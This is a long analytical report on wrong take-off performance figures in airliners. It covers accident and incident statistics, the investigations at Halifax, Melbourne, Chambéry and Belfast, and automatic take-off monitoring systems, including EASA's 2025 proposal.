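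EASA attributes only one of the five fatal accidents, the 2004 crash of a cargo aircraft at Halifax, Canada, to a wrong take-off weight. The crew's laptop apparently still held the weight from the previous flight. That crash killed seven of the 283 people who died in the five accidents. In the other four, two aircraft took off from the wrong place, one was overloaded and badly balanced, and one had its flaps retracted. The total of 283 therefore greatly overstates the number of deaths caused by wrong calculations.

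EASA attributes two of the 118 occurrences to a mistake in manual calculation. This fits the idea that automation has removed arithmetic errors, but such cases would also be rare if hardly any crews still calculated by hand.

The lists overlap, so their totals can't be added together, and any agreement between them comes partly from counting the same flights. The Halifax crash, for example, is on both EASA's list and the ATSB's, and the ATSB took some of its cases from the French study.

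### Trouble with charts, damage from figures

Chase and Hiltunen (2014), in *An Examination of Safety Reports Involving Electronic Flight Bags*, found 335 human factors concerns in reports to the American reporting system and the UK Civil Aviation Authority. Most were about electronic charts, especially scrolling and zooming. Pilots also mentioned out-of-date information, distraction and inexperience with the device.

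Chase and Hiltunen collected investigation reports from Australia, France and Canada, which mainly concerned wrong take-off data. In the United States, an EFB contributed to two accidents, and in both the pilots misinterpreted the calculated landing performance. One crew had not had enough training. The other did not know about assumptions hidden in the calculation, so they depended on a figure they could not judge.

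The two sets of reports differ because pilots and investigators encounter different problems. Pilots use charts in every phase of flight, and a pilot who has to zoom in on one while taxiing notices the difficulty at once. But a pilot may calculate take-off figures only once per flight and never learn that one of them was wrong. Airlines that rely on pilots' complaints to decide what to improve may therefore improve the charts and neglect the take-off calculator.

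### What a count of reports leaves out

The number of reports about uncaught errors depends on five things:

reports = departures × errors per departure × share not caught × share noticed × share reported

Suppose crews and ground staff make one serious error in every 1,000 departures, or 1,000 errors in a million departures. If the checks miss 5 per cent of these errors, 50 aircraft take off with wrong figures. If crews notice half of those 50 cases and report 40 per cent of the ones they notice, there will be 10 reports.

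If errors were ten times as common but the checks missed only 0.5 per cent, 50 aircraft would still take off with wrong figures and there would still be 10 reports. The reports therefore can't be used to tell whether a system makes few errors or makes many and catches nearly all of them. Likewise, the ATSB's 31 cases are no evidence for its assumption that the defences usually work, because they include almost none of the errors that the defences stopped.

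Crews may notice only a small share of performance data errors. In 2007, engineers at Melbourne found that a Boeing 767 was carrying the performance manual for an aircraft with different engines. Crews had already used the manual for two flights without realising it was the wrong one. Only two of the speeds were wrong, by at most 8 knots. Those flights would not be in any database if the engineers had not found the mistake.

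The share of errors that people report depends on how their employer treats them. Before one airline automated its load control, staff had to report every loading error to a vice president, so nobody did. One person there told Berman and colleagues that the typical discrepancy found after departure was 3,000 lb (1.4 tonnes). The new system flags even trivial errors, such as two late bags weighing 60 lb. Because automation made errors visible, anyone comparing the airline's records from before and after would wrongly conclude that it had caused a great many of them.

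The same problem affects claims about trends. EASA states that its bulletins, training advice and improvements to procedures have not significantly changed the trend in reported occurrences. But a 2016 bulletin urged airlines to look for these errors. If they did, they would have found more, so reports could have stayed level or risen while flying became safer.

### Incidents per departure

Paper documents were involved in six of the ATSB's 20 foreign cases and laptops in five. We can't tell from these counts which method is safer without knowing how many departures used each.

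More incidents with electronic flight bags (EFBs) may simply mean that more crews use them. Suppose an airline group has four incidents in 200,000 departures with paper tables and ten in 1,000,000 departures with EFBs. The EFB departures have more than twice as many incidents, but their rate is 10 per million, against 20 per million for paper. If the remaining crews then switch to EFBs, paper incidents will fall to zero and EFB incidents will probably rise, even if nobody's performance changes.

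Comparisons of manufacturers have the same weakness. EASA's list contains 64 occurrences and ten accidents for Boeing aircraft, and 42 occurrences and three accidents for Airbus aircraft. To compare the risk, a researcher would need to know how many take-offs each fleet made and how many of its aircraft had warning systems or sent their figures by datalink.

Observing ordinary flights avoids part of this problem because the observer knows how many flights were observed. The ATSB cites a University of Texas analysis of 4,800 flights in which 26 per cent of crew errors occurred before departure or during taxi. But that percentage covers every kind of crew error, and serious errors in take-off figures are probably too rare for observers to count.

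### Slow take-offs in the recorded data

Flight data monitoring can cover far more flights than an observer. Aircraft record their speed, acceleration, pitch and engine settings, and airlines use software to search these recordings for unusual values. In a bulletin revised in 2021, EASA recommends using this monitoring to detect take-off problems that crews did not notice and to assess how often they happen and how severe they are.

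One sign of a wrong weight in recorded flight data is slow acceleration. An aircraft that should accelerate at 1.8 metres per second squared reaches 100 knots in about 29 seconds and 735 metres. If the thrust is too low for its weight and it accelerates a quarter more slowly, it needs 38 seconds and 980 metres. The crew can easily miss this because they don't time the take-off, and because normal take-offs vary with weight and reduced thrust. A program given the weight, thrust, wind and slope can calculate how long the take-off should have taken.

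The second trace is a speed that doesn't match the aircraft's weight. If the crew of the invented flight made their mistake only on the tablet, the recording would show a 230-tonne aircraft raising its nose at 129 knots instead of about 150. If the error was in the loadsheet, the recorded weight may also be wrong, in which case the speed will appear normal, though slow acceleration might still reveal the error.

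A dragging brake or a change in the wind can also slow an aircraft and trigger an alert from the program, so the airline has to compare the recording with the loadsheet and the crew's entries to check whether somebody entered a wrong figure. Small errors are hard to find. The missing 100 passengers in the earlier example changed the speed by less than three knots, and differences in how promptly pilots raise the nose may account for that much variation.

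Monitoring is still the most promising way to get a rate, because the same recordings supply both the suspicious take-offs and the total number of take-offs. An airline replacing paper tables with tablets could recalculate the figures for every departure in the year before and the year after, and compare the proportions that were wrong. It would have to use the same thresholds in both years and allow for changes in routes and aircraft. Berman and colleagues, the ATSB and EASA all count reported or investigated cases, so their totals cannot replace this comparison.

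Some aircraft record a weight that doesn't depend on what anyone enters. After an Airbus A330 took off from Jamaica in 2008 using takeoff speeds meant for a much lighter aircraft, investigators found that its systems had sensed the actual weight and balance and sent them to the flight recorder, but not to any display the crew could see.

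## Accident investigations in which a computed figure was wrong

Accident investigators can rerun a calculation on the same software and, if the voice recorder survives, time each check to the second. This lets them trace a wrong figure from data entry to its use on the runway. The errors in these cases arose in different ways, so a check that would have caught one would often have missed another.

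### A weight left over from the last flight

On the night of 14 October 2004, a Boeing 747 freighter of the cargo airline MK Airlines tried to take off from Halifax, Canada. It weighed about 354 tonnes, but the crew used speeds and thrust for 240 tonnes. That was the aircraft's weight on its previous take-off, from Bradley airport in Connecticut. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) investigated, and TSB's *Reduced Power at Take-off and Collision with Terrain* gives the results that the airline's laptop program would have produced for each weight:

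| | 354 tonnes | 240 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 150 knots | 123 knots |
| VR | 162 knots | 129 knots |
| V2 | 172 knots | 137 knots |
| Engine pressure ratio, a measure of thrust | 1.60 | 1.30 |

The pilot pulled back on the control column at 130 knots, with about 1,000 metres of runway left. The nose rose, but the aircraft stayed on the ground and its tail struck the runway. The crew did not push the thrust levers forward until the last 180 metres of runway. The aircraft left the ground beyond the end of the runway, hit an earth bank and lost its tail. All seven people on board died.

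The laptop program opened with all the entries from the previous flight. When a user left its separate weight and balance page, the program copied the weight shown there into the take-off calculation, replacing whatever the user had typed, without notice. A first officer could therefore type 353 tonnes, look at the weight and balance page, return, press "calculate" and get speeds for 240 tonnes. The program would have flagged 353 tonnes as too heavy for the runway at the lower of its two thrust ratings, but it did not flag a weight that was too low.

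MK Airlines had sent its pilots a 46-page manual that mentioned this feature twice. A two-page summary followed, one page for pilots and one for loadmasters, and only the loadmasters' page mentioned the feature. Most crew members had no formal training on the program, and nobody tested whether they could use it.

Two checks could have exposed the error. The captain should have repeated the calculation independently. The crew should also have set their airspeed markers from a separate table, which gave a VR of 160 knots for 350 tonnes, and compared them with the laptop's speeds. The 30-knot difference would have been hard to overlook. The TSB concluded that the crew did not make this gross error check and most likely skipped the independent calculation too.

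Fire had destroyed the voice recording, so the investigators had to infer most of this. They tried the other plausible mistakes on the laptop, but the zero fuel weight, the landing weight and a mistyped 253 tonnes each gave a higher VR than the crew had used. Only the Bradley weight reproduced both the speed and the thrust. This is strong evidence that the program used the Bradley weight, but much weaker evidence of who entered what or why nobody noticed.

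The crew probably wrote the correct weight, 353 tonnes, by hand on the take-off card, next to the wrong speeds. If so, the card helped hide the error, because anyone who compared it with the loadsheet would have found that the weights agreed. The laptop could print a card showing the weight it had used to calculate the speeds. Managers had discussed the risk of copying errors but kept the handwritten card.

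A smaller accident of the same kind happened at Chambéry, France, in April 2012. AAIB (2013), a bulletin from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes a Boeing 737 that had flown in empty and was leaving with 131 passengers. The captain switched the tablet on from standby and entered the airport and weather, but forgot to enter the weight. The tablet used the previous flight's weight, 46.3 tonnes, instead of the correct 52.9, and gave a rotation speed (VR) of 127 knots instead of 139. The tail scraped the runway during takeoff, and a broken spring that made the controls unusually light contributed to this. Both pilots felt a judder but thought it was turbulence, and they learned of the damage only after landing at Gatwick.

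The flight management system held the correct weight, which both pilots had just checked against the loadsheet. It had also calculated take-off speeds. The captain typed the tablet's speeds over them, as was normal at the airline, and did not notice that the two sets differed.

The airline let the tablet keep old entries so that the crew could recalculate without retyping everything if the runway changed at the last minute. The AAIB accepted that retyping under pressure would also create errors. But the feature, which was meant to reduce task demand in the busiest minutes, made it possible to skip entering the weight during an ordinary turnaround. The airline and its supplier later agreed that the program should clear the fields when it starts or when the user enters a new airport, which keeps most of the benefit.

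Crews can also use out-of-date figures from paper cards. In 2001, the crew of a Boeing 747 freighter leaving Anchorage forgot to allow for about 45 tonnes of added fuel and used the performance cards from their previous landing. The tail struck the runway during takeoff, and the crew learned of the strike at their destination.

### The same airline with paper charts

An MK Airlines crew had made an error of almost the same size two years before Halifax, without a computer. At Sapporo, Japan, in July 2002, a first officer worked out the figures for a 747 from paper charts and wrote 258 tonnes on the card instead of 358. The captain checked the card and found it correct, and also signed a loadsheet that showed 358 tonnes. During the take-off run, the crew noticed the aircraft accelerating too slowly and rejected the take-off at 30 to 40 knots. They found the mistake, redid the card and departed.

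| | Sapporo 2002 | Halifax 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Paper charts | Laptop |
| Error in weight | 100 tonnes too low | 114 tonnes too low |
| Weight on the card | Wrong | Probably right |
| Gross error check | Made, with the wrong weight | Not made |
| Comparison with the loadsheet | Missed the difference | Probably showed no difference |
| Crew noticed slow acceleration | At 30 to 40 knots | Near the end of the runway |

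The wrong number was visible on the paper card, and a careful comparison with the loadsheet would have revealed it. That comparison was probably useless with the laptop. The gross error check would have worked at Halifax but not at Sapporo, where the crew looked up the check speeds using the same wrong weight, so the check was not independent.

An experienced crew using paper charts accepted a figure 100 tonnes too low. They may have detected the error early because people who work with tables know their aircraft better, but the difference could be explained equally well by conditions at Halifax, where the crew took off in the dark after almost 19 hours on duty.

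The Dutch Safety Board investigated a similar pair of incidents at Transavia. The crew in the 2014 incident had calculated manually, and by the second incident, in 2015, the airline had moved to an electronic flight bag. As at MK Airlines, the new method did not end the problem, though two incidents can't show whether it became rarer.

### One digit at Melbourne

The best-documented case is an Emirates Airbus A340 that left Melbourne for Dubai on 20 March 2009 with 275 people on board. The ATSB's *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011) reconstructs the preparation from the voice recording. The flight management system showed a take-off weight of 361.9 tonnes, and the first officer meant to add one tonne for late changes. He typed 262.9 into the laptop instead of 362.9, probably by hitting the 2 key instead of the adjacent 3.

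| | 362.9 tonnes | 262.9 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 149 knots | 143 knots |
| VR | 161 knots | 145 knots |
| V2 | 173 knots | 154 knots |
| Assumed temperature | 43°C | 74°C |
| Flap setting | 3 | 1+F |
| Green dot speed | 265 knots | 225 knots |

The square-root rule gives a VR of 137 knots for the lower weight. The laptop calculated 145 because it also optimised the flap setting and selected one with less flap, which requires higher speeds. The higher speed partly hid the mistake, and V1 was only six knots too low. Green dot speed, the most efficient speed with flaps and wheels retracted, depends only on weight and altitude. It was 40 knots too low, exactly as the rule predicts, so it is by far the best of these speeds for a gross error check.

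Emirates had such a check, and four others that could have caught the weight.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Captain inspects the laptop entries | The captain took 29 seconds, mostly in silence, and was distracted |
| Both pilots compare the laptop's weight with the FMS aloud | They did not do it |
| Both silently compare the FMS weight with the one written on the flight plan | They either skipped it or missed the difference |
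| First officer reads both weights aloud | The first officer read 361.9 correctly, then "326.9", then "362.9" |
| Captain compares the two green dot speeds | The captain heard 265, hesitated and said "yes" |

The fourth check nearly caught the error. The flight plan showed 262.9, copied from the laptop. The first officer knew that the weight should be about 362, assumed the figure had been miscopied, and changed the 2 to a 3 on the plan. But the speeds calculated from the wrong weight stayed in the aircraft.

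The captain had read out the laptop's green dot speed of 225 knots about a minute before hearing 265. The two speeds should have agreed within two knots but differed by 40, though both ended in 5. The flight plan had no set place to write down the first speed, so the captain may have been comparing 265 with a figure recalled from memory.

Earlier successful checks may have made this error harder to notice. Both pilots had seen the airline's procedures catch laptop errors before and trusted them to do so again. The first officer had mostly seen small errors, from adding the allowance or changing the fuel, and was used to looking at the right-hand digits, but this time the wrong digit was on the left.

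The figures did not look strange to the Melbourne crew either. Over the previous two months, the four pilots on board (two were there as relief) had flown three types of Airbus at take-off weights from about 150 to 370 tonnes. Their take-off speeds had varied by more than 50 knots, and the captain and first officer said that the figures had become "just numbers". This supports the idea that crews can lose their sense of magnitude, but the cause differs from the usual one. These pilots had seen so many figures, for such different aircraft and runways, that no figure was normal, so tables might not have helped them much.

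The first officer noticed that the assumed temperature looked high and meant to look into it, but other tasks came up, and there were more checks to come.

The aircraft needed 2,496 metres of runway to reach 145 knots. With the correct figures, it would have reached 161 knots in 2,065 metres. None of the four pilots sensed a problem until the red lights at the end of the runway became conspicuous. Their experience was little help because weight does not predict acceleration when take-offs use reduced thrust. On two flights just before the accident, the same aircraft took off at 246 and 267 tonnes, and its peak acceleration was 44 per cent lower at the heavier weight.

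The tail struck the runway with 265 metres left. The captain called for full thrust, prompted partly by the memory of reports about an earlier event at the airline. The aircraft took off beyond the end of the runway, hitting a light and several antennas, and landed safely after dumping fuel. Emirates then put a second laptop on every flight deck that lacked one and had each pilot calculate the figures separately. It also gave green dot speed its own space on the flight plan.

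### The right number in the wrong box

Some crews enter a correct figure in the wrong place. In August 1999, a Boeing 767 struck its tail at Copenhagen after someone entered the zero fuel weight as the take-off weight in a datalink message, according to the ATSB. At Johannesburg in March 2003, a flight engineer made the same mistake on a hand-held computer, entering 203.6 tonnes for a 747 that weighed 324.5 tonnes. By the rule that take-off speeds vary with the square root of weight, speeds calculated for the lower figure would be about a fifth too low.

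In July 2017, both pilots of a Boeing 737 leaving Belfast for Corfu calculated the take-off correctly on their own tablets (AAIB, *Report on the serious incident to Boeing 737-86J, C-FWGH*, 2018). They then had to enter two temperatures in the flight management computer: the outside air temperature, 16°C, and the assumed temperature for reduced thrust, 47°C. They entered the assumed temperature correctly but entered the outside temperature as −47°C.

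After a delay, the pilots recalculated, again correctly. They now needed an assumed temperature of 48°C, but the outside temperature was entered as −52°C. Somebody probably entered the temperature forecast for the top of the climb, according to the magazine Flight Safety Australia. That explanation is better than a minus sign added to the assumed temperature, which is what the first wrong entry looks like but doesn't fit the second.

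The computer calculated thrust for extremely cold air and so reduced it far too much. The engines' low-pressure rotors turned at 81.5 per cent instead of 93.3, and the engines delivered only 60 per cent of their maximum rated thrust. The 737, with 185 people on board (AAIB, 2017), lifted off at the very end of the runway and hit a light about 35 centimetres tall. An engine failure at the wrong moment could have been catastrophic.

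Independent calculation, the remedy that Emirates adopted after Melbourne, worked both times at Belfast. But it protects only the calculation, and the Belfast error came afterwards, when somebody typed the inputs for thrust into another computer. The tablets did not display the rotor speed for take-off, so the crew had no second value to compare with 81.5. The airline in the Belfast case later added the rotor speed to the tablets and required crews to compare the two values. It also began installing newer software that compares the typed temperature with the reading from the aircraft's own sensor.

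The crew sensed something wrong at 120 to 130 knots but did not add thrust until they were 4 km beyond the runway. The AAIB thought the delay less surprising than it sounds, because an automatic system sets the take-off thrust, pilots take their hands off the levers at V1, and they are trained to close the levers when a take-off fails, never to open them.

At Bristol in 2024, the crew entered the correct figures, but the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers automatically, disconnected, and the pilots did not notice that thrust was too low. Comparing every number in the cockpit before departure would not have revealed a problem.

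### An assumption the screen did not show

In December 2005, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 slid off a snowy runway at Chicago Midway, went through a fence and hit a car, killing a child. The crew had entered the conditions into a laptop, which calculated that the plane would stop with 560 feet (170 metres) to spare if braking was fair, and 40 feet (12 metres) if it was poor.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that these margins depended on assumptions the pilots did not know about. The program's calculations included prompt use of reverse thrust, but the pilots thought reverse thrust was left out and that using it would give them extra room. For poor braking, the program also used a tailwind of five knots, the airline's limit, although the screen showed the actual eight. The crew applied reverse thrust about 15 seconds after touchdown. The board named this delay as the main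 cause and linked it to the crew's unfamiliarity with the automatic brakes, which they were using for the first time.

Of these cases, Midway comes closest to a crew depending on a figure they could not judge. No entry was wrong, so a second pilot who repeated the calculation would also have got a margin of 40 feet. A pilot working from tables can overlook a footnote too, but a laptop that combines the steps into a single margin makes it harder for the crew to question what went into it.

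### Did workload cause the errors?

The circumstances of the four best-documented take-offs with wrong data vary too much for a busy cockpit to explain the errors, although many accounts of such errors include one.

| Flight | Schedule | Fatigue | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halifax 2004 | Hours late | Likely | Unknown |
| Chambéry 2012 | On time | Not named as a factor | Nothing unusual |
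| Melbourne 2009 | Seven minutes early | Unlikely | Several |
| Belfast 2017 | Delayed | Possible jet lag | Not named as a factor |

Melbourne is the only accident with a record detailed enough to test the idea. The crew were under no time pressure, and more than half an hour passed between the wrong entry and the take-off. An average workload rating for the whole preparation might well have been moderate, but other tasks overlapped with both the calculation and the check. Engineers were chatting with the crew throughout the 26 seconds the first officer took to do the calculation and copy the results. When the captain came to check the laptop, the first officer was preparing to read back a complicated clearance to the controller, and the comparison they missed required both pilots at once.

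This agrees with multiple resource theory. Workload, in the sense of a brief conflict between two tasks, is probably part of why the first two checks missed the error.

Overload explains the last two less well than expectation does. By then the engineers had left, the clearance was done, and the pilots were working through the loadsheet together. The first officer took 262.9 for a copying mistake, and the captain accepted a speed that differed by 40 knots from the one on the laptop. A quieter cockpit would have made the pilots more likely to catch the error earlier, but it would not have changed what they expected to see.

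At Halifax, fatigue makes workload a plausible contributor, because a tired pilot needs more effort for the same task. The TSB judged that fatigue likely increased the chance of an error and made it harder to detect. But the program would have replaced the weight without notice even if the pilot had been rested. At Chambéry, the pilots could not recall why they had left out a check they normally made. At Belfast, a wrong temperature was entered in the same box twice, before and after a delay. That looks more like a misunderstanding about what belonged there than a slip in a busy moment, although jet lag might have contributed.

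Workload therefore seems to have weakened some of the checks, most clearly at Melbourne, but not to have been the main source of the wrong figures. Those came from an adjacent key pressed by mistake, a stored weight, a confusing pair of temperature boxes and a hidden assumption. Reducing interruptions would be worthwhile, but an airline that did only that would leave most of these sources of error in place.

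### Hindsight and the flights nobody recorded

The pilots at Melbourne were looking at one plausible number among dozens, but every check looks like an obvious chance to catch the error to a reader who already knows that 262.9 is wrong. Hindsight affects the crews as well. The captain at Chambéry found the assumed temperature reasonable at the time and too high afterwards. At Melbourne, the first officer could not remember when the 2 had become a 3 until the investigators played the recording.

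Most cases don't have such a recording. Fire destroyed the one from Halifax, and the one from Chambéry had been overwritten by the time the aircraft reached Gatwick. The Belfast aircraft flew another 16 times before anyone downloaded its flight data, and by then the recording of the take-off was gone.

Even a complete record of an accident doesn't show how often the same conditions occur on flights that end safely. On other nights, Emirates crews presumably typed a wrong digit while engineers chatted in the cockpit, and the second pilot noticed and corrected it, but nobody kept those recordings. A busy cockpit before an accident, like a late change to the figures, is weak evidence of a cause unless it is less common on ordinary flights. To find out, an airline would have to record how crews handle interruptions on ordinary flights, including those on which somebody catches a mistake.

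The cases provide stronger evidence about equipment. Investigators can repeat the calculation and show that a laptop swaps one weight for another, regardless of who is using it or how busy they are. That finding doesn't depend on how often crews catch the error, and an airline can act on it after a single accident. Regulators have responded more slowly where the remedy was a new aircraft system. TSB (2026) closed its post-Halifax recommendation on take-off monitoring almost 20 years after issuing it and rated the response only "Satisfactory in Part".

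## Automatic checks on the figures and on the take-off

After the Halifax crash, Canadian investigators recommended a take-off performance monitoring system (TOPMS), which would warn the crew when an aircraft is not performing as it should during take-off. Engineers have proposed versions of it since the 1950s, and some airliners now carry parts of one. A TOPMS automates the check as well as the calculation, so its value depends on where the check gets its data and how much checking crews still do themselves.

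### Two tablets and one loadsheet

Suppose an agent leaves the 19.2 tonnes of freight off the loadsheet for the invented long-haul flight. The freight is in the hold, but the loadsheet gives a take-off weight of 210.8 tonnes instead of 230. Each pilot enters 210.8 correctly on a separate tablet. Both tablets give too little thrust and a VR of about 144 knots, which is six knots too low. The FMS also holds the wrong weight, because the crew entered the zero fuel weight from the same loadsheet.

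Hypothetical error rates illustrate how much the shared source matters. If each pilot independently mistypes one weight in 100, both will do so on about one flight in 10,000, and their tablets will match only if both make the same mistake. If the loadsheet is badly wrong on one flight in 1,000, the tablets will match on a wrong figure on every such flight. At least ten in every eleven undetected errors would then come from the loadsheet, and a third pilot entering the same loadsheet figures into a third tablet would not catch them.

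Berman and colleagues proposed sending data directly from one computer to another, comparing figures from independent sources, and weighing the aircraft with its own sensors. Direct transfer prevents copying errors, but it can remove a discrepancy that would have exposed another mistake. In the earlier example, the FMS still held 230 tonnes when the first officer typed 170 into the tablet. If the tablet had sent its weight to the FMS, both would have held 170. Berman and colleagues also warned that crews tend to accept transferred data uncritically.

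### Weighing the aircraft

An on-board weighing system measures the pressure or movement in the landing gear struts and calculates the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. On the flight with the missing freight, it would show about 230 tonnes, regardless of the weight on the loadsheet.

Manufacturers have been trying to build onboard weight and balance systems since the early 1940s, according to EASA. Airlines that used early systems, including KLM and Lufthansa, found them unreliable, inaccurate and slow to calibrate, and often removed them or switched them off. Airbus certified a system for the A330 and A340 in the 1990s that did well in service, but few customers wanted it, probably because of the cost. Very few aircraft have such a system today. A newer product from Avix Aero sends landing gear strut pressures to a data centre on the ground, which compares them with the loadsheet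 before departure.

The 2019 European standard covers only systems that crews use to verify the loadsheet. That use is safer, because an airline that took its weights from the sensors and stopped preparing a separate total would have no independent figure to check the sensors against.

### What each check can catch

The oldest automatic check of this kind is the take-off configuration warning, which American rules have required in new designs since 1978 and European rules since 1979. It sounds early in the take-off run if, for example, the flaps or trim are outside the range approved for take-off. It does not check whether the flap setting suits the aircraft's weight. In minutes of an August 2025 meeting published by RTCA (2025), an American avionics standards body, the pilots' union ALPA reports that pilots of aircraft without a test button often push the thrust levers fully forward and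 back before entering the runway to see whether the warning sounds.

Airbus has added a two-part take-off surveillance system (TOS1 and TOS2) and a take-off monitoring function (TOM). TOS1 improves the flap and trim checks and examines the weight and speeds in the FMS. TOS2 checks that the aircraft is on the intended runway and that the expected take-off fits into the distance available. From 30 knots, TOM compares the aircraft's actual acceleration with the expected acceleration. TOM triggers a red warning if the difference exceeds 15 per cent at 90 knots.

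The table applies these checks to three mistakes on the invented flight. The answers follow from how the checks work and are not test results.

| Check | 170 typed for 230, on the tablet only | Freight missing from the loadsheet | Take-off from the wrong intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on plausible weights | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Tablet compared with FMS | Catches | Misses | Misses |
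| Speeds compared with FMS weight | Should catch | Misses | Misses |
| Runway and position | Only if the runway looks too short | Probably misses | Catches if too little runway remains |
| Acceleration | Probably misses | Misses | Misses |
| On-board weighing | Catches, if compared with the tablet | Catches | Misses |

Plausibility limits reject absurd weight entries, such as 23 tonnes for an aircraft that weighs 122 tonnes empty. They have to accept a mistaken entry of 170 tonnes, because the same aircraft could weigh that on a short flight. A narrower limit based on the flight plan would catch this error but would also flag many genuine late changes.

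Comparing the tablet's figures with those in the FMS is a much stronger check, provided the crew entered the two weights separately. Many aircraft can't make this comparison automatically. At the August meeting, Embraer said electronic flight bags do not communicate with its aircraft's systems, so the pilots have to compare the figures themselves.

The acceleration check can miss an error in the FMS weight or in the tablet. Acceleration is roughly thrust divided by weight, so an aircraft that weighs 230 tonnes when the FMS holds 210.8 accelerates about 8 per cent more slowly than expected. The limit is 15 per cent, so the FMS weight would have to be about 35 tonnes too low to trigger the warning. If only the tablet is wrong, the FMS holds the right weight and the low thrust that the crew selected. An expected acceleration calculated from those two values would also be low, and the aircraft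 would match it.

TOS2 also relies on a stored runway database. If the airport has closed the last 500 metres of a runway for building work and announced this only in a notice to pilots, the function still counts that stretch as available.

How much protection a crew has therefore depends on the aircraft. At the end of 2024, every A350 had all three functions and every A380 had TOM, but only 4 per cent of the A320 fleet and 3 per cent of the A330 fleet had TOS2.

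### Why pilots seldom feel a slow take-off

None of the four pilots at Melbourne sensed that their aircraft was accelerating too slowly until it was close to the end of the runway. This is less surprising given how small the difference is early in a take-off. An aircraft that should accelerate at 1.8 metres per second squared, but accelerates 15 per cent more slowly, reaches 90 knots in 30 seconds instead of 26 and uses about 100 metres more runway. By 150 knots the extra distance has grown to almost 300 metres, but by then it may be too late to stop.

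Pilots can sense acceleration through the pressure of the seat and the inner ear. The shortfall in acceleration in this example is less than 3 per cent of the force of gravity and is present from the start, so the pilot feels no change. Acceleration also varies by more than this between normal take-offs, and pilots don't time them.

An uphill runway is even more deceptive, because the aircraft gains speed more slowly but the push on the pilot's back stays the same. The tilt adds as much pressure as the lost acceleration removes.

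Airbus reported at a January 2026 meeting that its automatic take-off monitor had given an alert on an aircraft whose brakes had not fully released (minutes in RTCA, *Takeoff Performance Monitoring System Strategy*, 2026).

 

An alert during the take-off run leaves the crew little time. At the reduced acceleration in the example, the aircraft takes about 11 seconds to go from 90 knots to a V1 of 123, and in that time the crew has to notice the warning, understand it and begin stopping the aircraft. Stopping unnecessarily is also dangerous. The committee's chairman, from Gulfstream, suggested at an April 2025 meeting that an unwarranted stop might be a minor event at 40 knots and a major one at 90 (minutes in RTCA, 2025). An erroneous warning to stop after V1 could be catastrophic. An alert at the gate takes the crew some time to deal with but involves none of this risk, so the earlier checks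 are preferable wherever they work.

### The dispute after Auckland

In March 2003, a Singapore Airlines Boeing 747 scraped its tail along the runway at Auckland. The crew had calculated the speeds for a weight 100 tonnes too low, and the captain raised the nose at 130 knots instead of 163. The FMS held the correct weight but accepted the low speeds the crew typed in. New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission wanted the FMS to flag speeds that did not match the weight.

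Boeing replied that such a check would not catch a wrong weight if the crew had used it for both the speeds and the FMS. It also argued that pilots would learn to disregard the alert if it gave nuisance warnings.

Boeing is right about a shared weight, and the missing freight is an example, but this shows only that the check is incomplete. The two weights differed at Auckland and again nine years later at Chambéry, where the crew overwrote the speeds the FMS had calculated and entered a VR that was 12 knots too low.

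The objection about nuisance warnings is harder to dismiss, because a tablet and an FMS can produce different speeds for good reasons. The tablet may use a different flap setting, for example. A threshold of one knot would produce constant warnings, but a threshold of ten knots would have caught the errors at both Auckland and Chambéry. Whether pilots would tolerate the remaining warnings depends on how often they occur.

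### How often the alerts occur

Airbus has since counted the alerts from its own system during ordinary flights of the A320 fleet and presented the figures at the January 2026 meeting.

| Alert | Per million take-offs | About one take-off in |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off speeds disagree | 5,000 | 200 |
| Take-off speeds not entered | 700 | 1,400 |
| Take-off speeds too low | 100 | 10,000 |
| Not on the runway entered in the FMS | 300 | 3,300 |
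| On a taxiway | 80 | 12,500 |
| Runway too short | 10 | 100,000 |

A pilot who makes 400 take-offs a year would see the first alert about twice a year, but the alert for low speeds only once in 25 years, which is hardly often enough to make anyone disregard it. The figures therefore weaken Boeing's second objection, at least for a check that looks only for speeds that are clearly too low. The evidence is not conclusive, because Airbus did not separate justified alerts from unjustified ones, and its system differs from the one the New Zealand investigators wanted.

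The counts also leave out any wrong figures the system missed. A weight that is wrong everywhere it appears produces no alert, so it is not in the table.

### The European proposal

EASA proposed in 2025 to make such systems compulsory. They would check the take-off figures in the aircraft's systems, check the aircraft's position and heading, and monitor its performance during the take-off run.

EASA's *Proposed amendment to CS-25* (2025) would require the first two on all new designs of large aeroplane. It would require the third only on those with a maximum take-off weight of at least 35 tonnes that carry cargo or have more than 19 passenger seats, which would exclude most business jets and regional turboprops. The draft converts 35,000 kg to 71,162 lb, but the correct figure is 77,162 lb.

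Starting six years after the regulation takes effect, newly built aircraft of existing designs would have to meet the same requirements if they are used for commercial transport. Airlines would not have to modify aircraft already in service. EASA expects 92 per cent of the fleet to have the system after 25 years, so some crews would fly without it for decades.

### A 90 per cent estimate

To estimate the benefit, EASA went through its list of 118 investigated occurrences and judged which functions could have prevented each one.

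| Function | Cases it could have prevented |
|---|---|
| Checking the entered figures | 35 |
| Checking the position | 61 |
| Monitoring the take-off run | 50 |
| At least one of these three | 105 |
| On-board weighing | 17 |
| On-board weighing and none of the other three | 8 |

The 105 cases are 89 per cent of the total, but this figure is an engineering judgement. EASA did not test the functions with crews and assumed in each case that the alert would come in time and that the pilots would respond correctly. For example, if the system alerted crews in 90 per cent of those cases and they responded correctly to 90 per cent of the alerts, the share would fall to 72 per cent.

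The total also depends more on checks of runway position, which account for 61 of the cases, than on checks of the entered figures, which account for only 35. Wrong weights caused a larger share of the accidents than of the occurrences, so counting every occurrence equally is a poor way to estimate how many accidents the system would prevent.

On-board weighing could have prevented 17 of the occurrences, which is surprisingly few given that 31 involved a wrong take-off weight. EASA based its count on comparing the measured weight with the one in the FMS, which was presumably right in many of those 31 cases. EASA does not propose to require weighing. The eight cases that only weighing could have prevented involved an unexpected centre of gravity, and nobody was hurt in them.

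The costs are also estimates, based on manufacturers' figures. Developing and certifying the system would cost about €8 million for a manufacturer's first airliner type and half as much for each later one. Over ten years, EASA estimates the total at €87.5 million for aircraft already in production and about €16 million for new designs. It considers airlines' costs for training and new procedures acceptably low but does not calculate them. It also does not estimate the effect on pilots' workload.

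### Objections and unwanted alerts

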